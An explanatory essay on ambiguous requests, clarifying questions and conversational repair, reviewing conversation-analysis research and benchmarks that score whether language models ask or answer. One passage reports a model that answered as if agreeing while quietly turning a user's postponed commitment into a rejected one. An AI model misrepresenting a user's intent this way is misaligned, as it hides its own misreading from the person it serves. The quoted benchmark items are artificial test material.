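# Single-turn ambiguity tests and repair in multi-turn conversation

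## Ambiguous requests, clarifying questions and repair

People often make ambiguous requests, both to each other and to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and clarify what they meant as the conversation goes on. Researchers have built benchmarks that give a large language model, the kind of program these assistants run on, one unclear request and score whether it asks a question or answers. Real conversations usually continue after that. The user may correct the answer, add to it or ask for something else, and how much a wrong first answer matters depends on those later turns.

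Suppose that on 20 May an employee types "Chart last quarter's sales." The company's fiscal year starts on 1 February, so its last complete fiscal quarter ran from February to April. The last calendar quarter ran from January to March. The assistant has the monthly figures and can draw either chart.

Before answering, the model could ask a clarifying question about what the user wants, such as "Do you mean the calendar or fiscal quarter?" It could guess what the user meant and return January to March without stating that assumption. It could make the same guess and state the assumption in a caption. It could also draw both charts.

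The clarifying question makes the employee read and type before seeing anything, but it leaves little risk of a wrong chart. The silent guess is quickest when it is right, but when it is wrong the employee has to notice, and a hurried reader could easily miss the mistake because both charts include February and March. A caption adds a few words to read and makes the mistake easy to see. Two charts cover both possibilities, but each further interpretation would add more to read. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, note that listing several interpretations in one response can be inefficient in interaction.

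### Ambiguity and underspecification

A request is ambiguous when it has two or more readings that call for different answers. "Last quarter" is ambiguous in this company because the calendar and the fiscal year give different months. A request is underspecified when it leaves out details the right answer depends on. The employee's request is also underspecified, because it doesn't say whether to show one total per month or a line for each region, or whether to subtract returned goods. If the employee's manager needs regional figures, a chart of totals is wrong even if it covers the right months.

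In practice, ambiguity and missing detail differ in what the user believes they have already said. An employee in the finance department, where "quarter" always means the fiscal quarter, thinks the request was complete. An employee who left out the regions would agree, if someone pointed it out, that the request did not mention them, and may not have decided yet. An ambiguity usually has only a few possible readings, so the assistant can cover them in one question. The list of details that could be missing is open-ended and includes currency, returns, regions, chart type and comparison with last year. Most of these make no difference to most users, so an assistant that asked about all of them would be useless.

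The line between ambiguous and underspecified requests is not sharp. Almost any missing detail can be described as a choice between two readings ("total sales" or "sales by region"), and writers use the terms loosely. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines a head of state who tells an AI assistant to prepare a letter to a defence ministry without saying whether the action sought is preparatory or executive. The assistant settles on the more consequential reading, and the trouble arises because nothing in the exchange reveals that it made a choice. Abbaschian calls the instruction underspecified, but it is also ambiguous because it has two opposed readings.

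### What the user's next turn can do

Suppose the assistant has returned the chart for January to March, and the employee types "Split it by region." If the employee wanted regions from the start, this is gradual disclosure, in which the user supplies parts of one unchanged request over several turns. The assistant should keep what it has and add the split.

The employee might instead type "No, I meant the fiscal quarter." This is repair, the steps by which speakers notice and fix a misunderstanding. The employee still wants what they wanted in the first turn, but the assistant misread the request and must discard anything it based on the January figure.

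Or the employee types "Actually, show the whole year." This is a change of mind, in which the user replaces an earlier requirement with a new one. The first chart may have been right when the assistant drew it, and a clarifying question about the quarter would not have prevented the extra turn.

The wording does not always show which of these has happened. A user who writes "Use the fiscal quarter" may have meant it all along or may have changed their mind after seeing the calendar chart. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to know what the user wanted at the beginning, which is easy when the researcher wrote the task and hard when working from logs of real chats. An experiment that cuts a complete instruction into pieces and feeds them to a model one at a time tests gradual disclosure. It does not test how the model responds to correction, because nobody has told the model that it misunderstood.

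People give each other information gradually too. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe an expert helping a novice assemble a pump. The expert says to take the spout, describes it, waits for "Okay", and only then says where it goes. The novice acknowledges each instalment and waits for the next. An assistant that draws a finished chart after the first instalment of a request has treated that instalment as the whole request.

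### Who starts a repair and who completes it

The study of repair comes from conversation analysis, a field that sociologists founded. Conversation analysts record natural talk, transcribe it down to the pauses and overlaps, and look for practices that speakers share. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks chose the word "repair" over "correction" because much of what they found involved no error. Speakers search for a forgotten name or restart a sentence with no audible error, and they let plain mistakes go by. Conversation analysts call whatever a repair deals with its "trouble source".

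They then separate the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it. Often the speaker does both, as when one woman in their recordings says "this year I mean this quarter". A listener can also start a repair that the speaker completes. Ken asks whether Al is here today, Dan says yes, Roger says "He is?" after a two-second pause, and Dan amends his answer to "Well he was." Sometimes a speaker gets stuck on a name and the listener supplies it. The listener can also do both, as when one speaker describes a group as just playing around and the other substitutes "fooling around". With a clarifying question, the listener starts a repair that the speaker completes, as when the assistant asks "Calendar or fiscal?" and the employee answers.

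The "preference" in the title refers to the order in which speaker and listener get chances to make a repair, not to what people like. The speaker has the first chance, during the turn that contains the trouble and just after it. The listener's chance comes in the next turn, but listeners commonly wait a moment longer before taking it, which gives the speaker more time to step in. The speaker then has another chance in the third turn. Nearly all repairs start within these three turns. When listeners do step in, they mostly point out the trouble and leave the speaker to fix it, even if they know the answer. For example, a boy counting during a game of water tag skipped from six to eleven, and the other children said "Eleven?" until he got to seven by himself.

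Clarification requests are stronger when they locate the problem more precisely. "Huh?" signals only that something went wrong. "Who?" or "Where?" identifies the missing item, repeating part of the sentence narrows the problem further, and "You mean" followed by a guess needs only a yes. Listeners prefer the stronger forms, and will break off a weak one halfway to use a stronger one. "Calendar or fiscal?" is therefore a stronger request than "Could you clarify your request?" Lachenmaier and colleagues' review of earlier studies suggests that language models, by default, often produce weak, generic questions that miss the actual problem.

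Listeners often prompt speakers to repair what they have said. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, recorded informal talk among families and friends in twelve languages from eight language families, including Dutch, Lao, Mandarin, the Ghanaian language Siwu and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of talk, they counted 2,053 repairs begun by a listener, about one every 1.4 minutes. On average, the listener's prompt and the speaker's fix together were about as long as the turn they repaired.

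The figure covers only repairs that a listener starts, with a "Huh?", a "Who?" or a "She had a boy?". It excludes cases where a speaker corrects a misunderstanding after hearing the reply, so Abbaschian is wrong to cite it as the rate of repair in general. Some of these repairs also concern hearing. When there was noise during the original turn, the estimated chance that the listener would choose an open "Huh?" over something more specific rose from 39% to 78%, and typed requests have no noise of that kind. The finding is good evidence that people tolerate frequent small questions when they talk face to face, but it doesn't establish how often an assistant should ask them.

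### Correction after the reply

If the assistant does not ask a clarifying question, it is up to the user to correct any misunderstanding. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, describes how people do this in conversation. A says something, and B replies without seeing a problem in it. The reply shows A how B understood the first turn, and if B misunderstood, A can correct the misunderstanding. Schegloff calls this third-position repair, counting the misunderstood turn as the first position and the reply as the second.

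One of his cases comes from a civil defence headquarters. Annie, the press officer, asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. "Most of 'em," the engineer answers, and starts pointing. Annie cuts in to say she means the roads, not the shelters. The engineer says "Oh!" and, after eight seconds, begins a new answer with Broadway. The chart exchange can follow the same pattern. In the first turn the employee types "Chart last quarter's sales", in the second the assistant returns a chart of January to March, and in the third the employee types "No, I don't mean the calendar quarter, I mean the fiscal one."

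Such corrections usually open with "no", then reject the wrong reading and finish with the right one, often after "I mean". Speakers may leave parts out, but they nearly always keep this order, and will even break off mid-phrase to insert a part they skipped. Schegloff argues that a speaker who says "no" here is repairing their own earlier words, not disagreeing. The last part of the correction gives the listener another chance to respond to the first turn. The employee wants a new answer to the original request that includes February to April, and isn't disputing the January figure, so an assistant that defends its arithmetic has misunderstood the correction.

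Lachenmaier and colleagues apply this vocabulary to language models, treating a model's clarifying question as second-position repair and a user's correction as third-position repair. Their experiments, however, used mathematics problems and follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" and "Shouldn't it be" with another number. These follow-ups are closer to Roger's "He is?" than to Annie's correction, since the user is challenging the model's answer, not returning to something they said themselves. A model might handle one kind of follow-up well and the other badly.

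A third-position correction usually comes in the third turn, but it can come much later, because the speaker can't make it until a reply exposes the misreading. One caller to a radio show used the word "rob" about bored suburban teenagers. He explained that he meant school vandalism, such as broken windows, only after the host mentioned a kid who robs a store, a page and a half later in the transcript. Similarly, a misreading of a chart labeled only "Q1" could go unnoticed until a colleague's totals fail to match.

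Occasionally the listener discovers the misunderstanding. A visiting researcher, Marty, asks the receptionist, Loes, whether she has a calendar. She says yes and reaches for the one on her desk. Marty asks if she has one that hangs on the wall, and she says "Oh, you want one." Schegloff calls this fourth-position repair and had only a handful of examples, since so few misunderstandings last that long. An assistant could do something similar. If the employee looks at the chart and asks "Where is April?", the question strongly suggests that the employee meant the fiscal quarter.

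Repair depends on a reply that reveals the misreading. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes replies that hide it. During a coding session, Bensen wrote that the project would return to a framework and unify with it some day, but that today he needed a way out. The model answered "That's the right call today" and promised a plan with no "later we'll unify" in it. The reply sounded like agreement but turned a postponed commitment into a rejected one. Bensen later showed the exchange to models from ten families, and none identified the reversal without help. This is thin evidence, since it consists of two cases from Bensen's own sessions, with Bensen as the only rater. Still, it suggests that captions should be worded carefully. "Assuming the calendar quarter" shows the employee an assumption they can correct, while "The calendar quarter, as you asked" presents it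 as a choice they made when they didn't.

Users may also correct a machine less often than they would a person. Abbaschian cites 2016 work by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to start a repair when they knew they were talking to an artificial agent.

### The effort of being understood

The employee could have prevented the problem by typing "Chart sales for February to April." Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, explain why people so often don't. They propose a principle of least collaborative effort, in which speaker and listener try to minimize the total work they both do from the first attempt until both accept that the listener has understood, whereas older theories held that the speaker looks for the shortest phrase that would pick out the right thing. Work saved on the first phrase may be needed later to fix it. Speakers put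 less work into the first phrase when they are short of time, when the full description would be too much to take in at once, or when they cannot know what the listener will accept. For example, the employee may not know that the assistant counts in calendar quarters.

Their evidence comes from a matching game. Two students sat on either side of a screen with the same twelve abstract figures, and one had to get the other to put them in a given order, six times over. In the first round, one student described a figure as looking like a person ice skating, except with two arms sticking out in front. By the sixth, it was "the ice skater". In the first round, 35% of placements involved further checking after the partner had accepted a description. The share fell to 12% in the second round and stayed at 6% or below after that. An observer who left after one round would have seen the checking but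 not how much less was needed later. A clarifying question may also reduce later work, because once the employee has said "fiscal", the assistant doesn't need to ask next time.

How well the listener has to understand depends on the purpose. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs compare telling someone where you live so that they can find the house with telling them at a party to break the ice. Similarly, a request for a chart for the board has to be understood better than a request for a chart for a quick look. People mostly accept what they have heard by carrying on, which shows only that they believe they have understood. An employee may say thanks and paste the January-to-March chart into a slide without realizing it is the wrong chart.

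The balance shifts with the medium. Clark and Brennan use "grounding" for the process by which people establish that they have understood each other well enough, and they list eleven "costs" that it can involve. The speaker bears those of formulating and producing an utterance, the listener bears those of receiving and understanding it, and both share the rest, which include delay, changing speakers, making a fault and repairing it. Changing speakers takes almost no effort face to face, so a listener who missed the end of a question can ask "have a car?" and get a "yeah" at once. It takes more effort between two people at linked keyboards, because typing is slow and each has trouble seeing when the other has finished, so people do more within each turn. In letters, a repair that relies on the other person is so difficult that writers revise before they send. Writing also makes it easier to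 abandon a repair. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that users of that discussion site start repairs widely but often leave them uncompleted.

A chat with an assistant is most like the linked keyboards, since turns come in order and earlier messages stay on the screen, but the user can also revise a message before sending it, as a letter writer can. On this account, a clarifying question should take more time and effort than it does in speech, because the employee has to read it, type an answer and wait again. A wrong guess should also take more time and effort to repair, because the employee has to inspect the chart, find the fault and type the correction. The medium alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the assistant should ask or guess. Clark and Brennan add that faults tend to snowball, and that they do more harm the graver the failure they lead to. A wrong chart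 is easy to correct a minute after the assistant has drawn it, but much harder once someone has based a sales forecast on it.

One part of the theory fits assistants poorly because it adds up the effort of two people, and here only one party is a person. The assistant can draw a second chart in seconds, so nearly all the effort worth saving is the employee's reading, checking, typing and waiting. A human analyst who needed an hour to draw the chart would be wise to ask about the quarter first, but an assistant that needs five seconds may reasonably guess, provided the employee can see what it assumed.

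## What single-turn ambiguity tests score

A single-turn ambiguity test is a list of requests, some clear and some unclear. The test's makers label each request "ask" if they think a good assistant would ask a clarifying question first, and "answer" if they think it would simply answer. The tester sends each request to the model and takes only its first response. A person or, more often, a second language model then classifies that response as a question or an answer. The model gets a point if the classification matches the label.

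A single-turn ambiguity test would label the request "Chart last quarter's sales" as "ask". A model would get the point for asking whether the user meant the calendar or fiscal quarter. A chart of January to March would score zero, even if the user wanted those months and the caption stated the assumption.

### Ten requests and three ways to respond

Suppose a test labels six of its ten requests "ask" and the other four "answer", and a model that tries to tell them apart responds as follows.

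| Request | Label | Model's response |
|---|---|---|
| Chart last quarter's sales | ask | asks |
| Email the report to Chris (the company has two) | ask | asks |
| Convert these prices to dollars (US or Canadian) | ask | answers |
| Rank our customers by size (revenue or staff) | ask | asks |
| Move the meeting to next Friday (this week's or the week after) | ask | answers |
| Who ran the Paris office? (no year given) | ask | asks |
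| Chart total monthly sales for February to April | answer | asks |
| What is 15% of 240? | answer | answers |
| Put these names in alphabetical order | answer | answers |
| Translate "good morning" into French | answer | answers |

Accuracy is the share of the ten responses that match the label, here seven. Precision is the share of the model's questions that fell on items labelled "ask", here four out of five. Recall is the share of items labelled "ask" on which the model asked, here four out of six. Many tests also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is useful to compare these scores with those of two programs that never read the request.

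| Policy | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 60% | 60% | 100% | 75% |
| Always answer | 40% | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| The model above | 70% | 80% | 67% | 73% |

Always asking gets perfect recall and a better F1 than the model that tried to tell which requests were unclear. Accuracy ranks the model and the two constant policies sensibly here, but only because of the mix of items. If two requests in ten were unclear, always answering would be 80% accurate. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, tested a small Llama model on conversations about company accounts, where about four turns in five were clear. It chose the labelled action on 81% of turns but asked on only 0.3% of the ambiguous ones. A single score is therefore hard to interpret unless the scores for always asking and always answering are reported with it.

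### From listing every answer to asking

The labels originated in *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), a project that paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several plausible answers. For example, the first Harry Potter film "came out" on 4 November 2001 at its London premiere and on 16 November in cinemas. The system had to find all the answers and rewrite the question to fit each one. Min and colleagues preferred this to asking clarifying questions, which they thought would prolong the user's search.

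Later researchers used the same material to study clarifying questions. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) paired each of 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question that a language model drafted and people revised. For *CLAMBER*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) assembled about 12,000 items from several datasets, each with a yes-or-no ambiguity label and, if ambiguous, a clarifying question. Where they drew on AmbigQA, they counted a question as ambiguous if it had several answers and clear if it had one. Min and colleagues had compiled the lists of answers so that a system could give them all, but Zhang, Qin and colleagues treated a list of several answers as a reason to withhold an answer.

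Zhang and colleagues asked five models to judge whether each of 3,600 requests from the set was ambiguous. ChatGPT did best, with an average accuracy of 54%, and the smaller models tended to call most requests ambiguous. On items with an unclear pronoun, such as "When did he land on the moon?", two Llama 2 models scored 50.00% on accuracy and 33.33% on F1. A program that gave every item the same label would get the same scores if half the items were ambiguous and F1 was averaged over the two labels. The models date from 2023, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but the yes-or-no label is still in use.

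### Labels on every turn

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the label to longer conversations. It has 1,020 ambiguous requests, mostly written by language models, with 85 for each of twelve kinds of ambiguity. Each request comes with a clarifying question and replies from six kinds of simulated user, which makes 6,120 conversations of two or three turns. Asked about the destination, dates and budget for a three-day trip, the precise user names Kyoto, three days in March and $800. The other users give vague answers, change the subject, contradict themselves, get a fact wrong (such as asking to see the Eiffel Tower in Kyoto), or refuse to choose and tell the assistant to proceed.

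Every turn is labeled Clarify or Answer. The label is Answer after the precise reply and the refusal, and Clarify after the other four replies. Luo and colleagues call it under-clarification when a model answers a turn labeled Clarify, and over-clarification when it asks a question on a turn labeled Answer. The conversations are fixed scripts, so the model's choice doesn't affect what the user types next, and no user corrects a wrong guess. Each turn is in effect a single-turn test with a longer prompt.

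The ten models' average scores across the six kinds of user ranged from 57.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) to 77.1% (Llama-3.1-70B). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.8% and OpenAI's o3 scored 64.2%. A program that always asked would score 66.7%, higher than o3, because asking is right for four of the six kinds of user.

Luo and colleagues conclude that models consistently ask too little and get worse as the conversation goes on. Their figures don't support this well. In the comparison of users, eight of the ten models were less accurate on the two users labelled Answer than on the four labelled Clarify, so they erred more towards asking. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to ask again after about 85% of refusals.

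The decline with depth may partly reflect how correct answers were counted. Every model's reported second-turn accuracy is within a point of the model's first-turn accuracy multiplied by its average over the six users. For o3, 71.8% times 64.2% is 46.1%, the reported figure. This would be expected if a conversation counted as right at the second turn only when the first turn was also right. Three models also scored higher on the third turn than on the second.

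### A rubric of missing points

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) describes AskBench, which lets the conversation continue and scores the outcome. It has 800 items, built from exam-style questions in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. In half of them, a language model removed or blurred details and listed the missing points in a rubric. One original question concerns a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain. The shortened version mentions only "a patient" with chest pain, and the rubric lists the age, the medical history, the sudden onset and the details of the heart trace. The other half keep the facts but add confident false claims, which the assistant has to correct.

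A judge model reads each of the assistant's messages and decides whether it is a question or a final answer. If it is a question, the judge plays the user and reveals only what the assistant asked for. The assistant normally has three turns and must answer on the last. For items with missing details, Zhao and colleagues report accuracy, coverage (the share of answered items on which the assistant resolved every point in the rubric before answering), and the share of items on which it asked a redundant question after resolving every point.

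| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Redundant questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% |

A researcher can use the rubric, but not an "ask" label, to see which detail the assistant failed to get. A small model trained on the rubrics also outperformed much larger ones on these items.

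To infer good behaviour from a high score on an ask-or-answer test, we must assume that the label is right for every user, that a wrong guess is a failure, that asking a question has either no downside or a fixed one, and that a good question leads to a good answer. AskBench relaxes some of these assumptions, and its results are useful for testing them.

### Is the label right for every user?

An "ask" label on "Chart last quarter's sales" is right for a company where people use both calendar and fiscal quarters. In the finance department, where everyone means the fiscal quarter, a clarifying question is a nuisance. The label is the same in both places because it depends only on the request's wording.

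The best evidence for the labels comes from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), whose benchmark removes details from complete requests. Two annotators judged 100 of the vague versions. Each chose to ask on at least 96% of those that were vague about intent and all of those that were vague throughout. Qwen3.5-27B, without a prompt to ask, asked on about 2%. A few bad labels are unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the annotators saw the complete request beside the vague one, so they knew what was missing, while an assistant sees only the vague version. The annotators also didn't have to answer the questions they approved of.

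Labels on naturally occurring questions are less reliable. Min and colleagues compared two workers' answer lists for the same question and found an average agreement of 60.8, where identical lists score 100. Reviewers changed the annotations for 24% of questions. Many of the ambiguities became apparent only after someone had read one or more Wikipedia pages.

In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that a question with several answers is ambiguous only if the answers conflict. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta are conflicting answers. AmbigQA also treats "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" as ambiguous, because workers listed a peak, a state and a country, but these answers don't conflict, since the tree stands in all three. Under their rule, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous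 are clear. A model that simply answered them would wrongly lose points under the earlier labels.

The right label may also depend on what the model knows. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. Under their rule, a model that knows both answers should ask which film the user means, a model that knows one should give it, and a model that knows neither should abstain. Lee and colleagues object to definitions of this kind because the labels change with every new model. The rule can also fail the user, because it considers only what the model knows. If a model knows only the 2016 answer, it gives the wrong name to a user who means the 1967 film, and the rule counts that as correct.

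*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared human and model questions in dialogues where one person tells another how to arrange blocks. The human questions did not correlate strongly with ambiguous wording. They were mostly about underspecification, where the instructions left out details of the task, as in "what color blocks?" or "diagonally or nah?"

### Is a wrong guess a failure?

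Ask-or-answer scoring marks every guess on an "ask" item as a failure, even when the guess is right. On AskBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 56.7% of the items with missing details, but it had obtained every missing detail on only 12.4%. So on at least 44% of the items, it answered correctly without all the details. Some of this is luck, since several of the source exams are multiple choice, and some of the details may not have mattered. Either way, ask-or-answer scoring would have counted these answers as errors.

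Zhao and colleagues also tried a strict version of the test, in which the first turn could contain only a question. On the items with false claims, Gemini's accuracy fell from 84% to 1% because it answered in the first turn on 387 of 400 items. Its coverage was still 73.5%, so it had corrected the user's false claims in most cases, but a turn too early to get credit. They describe this version as a stress test for situations where turns are scarce, not a model of ordinary conversation.

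A two-way label also has no category for answers that address the ambiguity themselves. A response giving both Harry Potter dates would have scored perfectly in 2020, but an ask-or-answer label counts it as a premature answer. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) returns to the older idea by training models to state each interpretation with its own answer in a single response. ClarifyMT-Bench's prompt rules this out by requiring every response to begin with either "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". A chart with "Assuming the calendar quarter" in its caption would have to count as an answer, the same as a chart with no caption.

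Even a wrong guess may do little harm if the user notices the mistake and can fix it in a few words. A test that stops after one response does not record whether that happens.

### What does a question cost?

A simple accuracy score doesn't penalize a question on an "ask" item, while a needless question loses one point, the same as a premature answer. In both cases, the score ignores how much effort the user needs to answer. "Calendar or fiscal?" takes a word to answer. But one AskBench rubric, for a child with a swollen abdomen, lists the exact age, vital signs, gestational age at birth, country of origin and a detailed dietary history. A parent might need an hour to find all that out, and might not have a blood pressure monitor. Zhao and colleagues count redundant questions, which catches questions that come too late but doesn't penalize any of the earlier ones. *One More Turn, Less Regret*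 (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does count the assistant's words against it, as part of a score for the whole conversation.

Asking clarifying questions may also make people less likely to notice errors in the response. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports a study in which 180 people read responses that contained an error, some after answering clarifying questions and some without. Participants said afterwards that they had noticed the error in 50% of cases without questions and 40% with them. They reported it in a follow-up message in 38% of cases without questions and 30% with them. Perhaps people who have just explained what they want assume that the assistant has understood, and check less carefully.

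Each condition had 180 responses, so the ten-point gap in noticing is a little under two standard errors even if every response is treated as independent. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, a clarifying question also affects later turns, and a wrong answer could be more dangerous after a question than without one. A fixed penalty per question would not account for this. It would be better to compare the expected loss from a particular question with that from a particular guess.

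### Does a good question lead to a good answer?

Most ask-or-answer tests stop at the clarifying question, so they don't measure what the model would do with the reply. Su and Healey followed the conversation through to the answer using PACIFIC, a benchmark of conversations about tables in company reports. Only some turns are ambiguous. For example, a user asks, "What is net sales from cream and other?", the assistant asks which year, the user wants both 2018 and 2019, and the assistant has to read two figures from the table.

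Su and Healey trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on conversations of this kind. GPT-4o played the user and judged the final answers. They measured how often each model chose correctly between asking a clarifying question and answering, and how often its final answer was correct when it chose correctly.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked on ambiguous turns, before training | 0.3% | 5.3% |
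| Asked on ambiguous turns, after training | 68.1% | 71.3% |
| Right answer after asking on an ambiguous turn | 28.4% | 18.0% |
| Ambiguous turns with both the right action and the right answer | 19.4% | 12.8% |
| Right answer after choosing to answer a clear turn | 38.0% | 35.7% |

The last three rows are for the trained models. Their rate of asking rose from almost nothing to about 70%, which an ask-or-answer test would have scored as a great success. But a user with an ambiguous question would have got a correct answer less than a fifth of the time.

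Su and Healey conclude that the bottleneck is interpreting the user's reply, but their results establish only the gap, not this explanation for it. The trained models got only 36–38% of clear turns right, where there was no reply to interpret, so much of the trouble is that small models are poor at reading financial tables. Some of the failures after clarification also came from asking the wrong question. The simulated user compared each question with a reference question and typed "irrelevant" if the two differed in meaning, so a model that asked about the product when the reference question was about the year still got credit for asking, but then had to answer without the information it needed.

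Still, a model's answers may not improve when it gets better at deciding when to ask. In another experiment, Su and Healey trained Llama on one-sentence reasons for asking or answering and supplied such reasons again during the test. Llama then asked on 96% of ambiguous turns, but only 13% of its answers after asking were right. The results for the two trained models in AskBench were similar. One model's coverage was 13 points higher than the other's, but it asked more redundant questions and got almost the same share of answers right.

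### What the tests are good for

Single-turn tests are still useful. They need one response per item and no simulated user, so a developer can run thousands of items on every version of a model for very little money. Every model also gets the same items, whereas in a live conversation, two models that ask slightly different questions get different replies and soon face different tasks. If a score falls from one version to the next, the developer can fairly easily find out why by looking at the items.

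Single-turn tests can also measure noticing an ambiguity separately from acting on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them labeled ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Part of the recognition is spurious, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. A score for the whole conversation would have obscured this gap, which matters because a developer needs a different remedy for a model that misses the ambiguity than for one that recognizes it and answers anyway.

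The prompt is worth checking before comparing scores from different tests. Qwen2.5-7B asked a clarifying question on 87% of the opening turns in ClarifyMT-Bench, where the prompt offers a choice between asking and answering. In Su and Cardie's test, where the prompt only requests an answer, it asked on no more than about 5% of ambiguous questions. The items also differ, but such a large gap suggests that the score depends heavily on whether the prompt offers asking as an option.

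Finally, some uses have no second turn. Suppose a program reads order emails overnight and dispatches the goods before anyone gets to work, and a customer with two standing orders writes "Send the usual." If the model guesses wrong, the wrong crate will be on a lorry before the customer can object. The model has only one response in which to act or hold the order for a person to check.

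## What happens when instructions arrive piece by piece

In an ordinary chat, the user can send a second message, and often uses it to supply something the first left out. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the answers. They gave 15 language models the same tasks in one message and in pieces, across more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They scored the answers rather than the decision to ask or guess. On average, the models scored 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces.

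### Cutting up an instruction

One of the tasks comes from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He loses 8 an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. Laban and colleagues cut this problem into five shards, which are pieces of the full instruction that the user reveals in separate turns. In outline, they are:

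1. How long does Jay need to get ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 altogether.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

The first shard always states the goal, and the others can come in any order. In the order above, the natural answer after four shards is three hours, and the fifth shard changes it to five. An assistant that has already answered "three hours" has to redo the sum, not just add to its answer.

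A language model made the shards by splitting each instruction into pieces and rewording them as things a person might type. The researchers then reviewed and edited every set by hand. They dropped instructions that yielded fewer than three pieces, and those where a model given all the pieces at once scored less than 80% of its score on the original instruction.

A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It sees the whole problem and the conversation so far, and on each turn it chooses the shard that fits best and rewords it. If the assistant asks how fast Jay works, the simulated user can reply with the third shard. Its prompt describes a lazy person in a hurry and limits it to one shard per turn, so an assistant that asks about the speed, the target and the melting in one message gets only one of the three. If the question matches no shard, the simulated user replies with something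 like "I don't know".

Before the first turn, the assistant sees only what the task requires, such as the layout of a database, and isn't told that details will come later. GPT-4o-mini sorts each reply into one of seven types, including a single clarifying question, a list of questions, a discussion of the problem and an answer attempt. The software extracts and scores the answer from each attempt. The conversation ends when an attempt is right or the shards run out. Laban and colleagues inspected a sample of these conversations and judged about 98% of them valid. This shows that the software mostly did what they intended, but it doesn't show that real users behave this way.

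### The same task in three forms

Each model received its tasks in three conditions. In FULL, it got the original instruction in one message. In SHARDED, it got the shards from the simulated user, at most one per turn. In CONCAT, it got all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list. CONCAT is a control for the rewording. If rewording the instruction into shards had lost something important, scores would fall in CONCAT as well as in SHARDED.

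The six tasks had 90 to 120 instructions each. In four of them, the assistant had to solve mathematics problems, write Python functions, write database queries or call software functions, for example to build a playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. Answers to these four tasks were either right or wrong and scored 100 or 0. In the other two, the assistant had to caption a table or summarise about twenty documents, and answers could score anything from 0 to 100.

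The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on a good home computer, to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each condition, except that Phi-4 and OLMo 2 13B did not do the summaries because the documents were too long for their context windows. The experiment cost about $5,000.

### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so ten runs of one instruction can end in different answers. If the ten scores are S₁ to S₁₀, then:

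- average performance is P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₁₀) / 10
- aptitude is A = the 90th percentile of the ten scores
- unreliability is U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Laban and colleagues calculate both, along with the model's average performance, for each instruction and then average the results over the instructions.

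They use an invented example to show why average performance is not enough. A model attempts ten instructions ten times each, and each attempt is marked right or wrong. When it gets each instruction whole, it solves nine of them every time and never solves the tenth, so it averages 90%. When it gets the instructions in pieces, it averages 60%. That drop could happen in several ways.

| | Result over ten runs | P | A | U |
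|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 9 instructions always right, 1 never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| In pieces, lower aptitude | 6 always right, 4 never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| In pieces, lower reliability | 6 right in seven runs, 3 right in six runs, 1 never | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| In pieces, some of both | 3 always right, 5 right in six runs, 2 never | 60 | 80 | 50 |

(For the last row Laban and colleagues give an unreliability of 60, but the scores they list work out at 50.)

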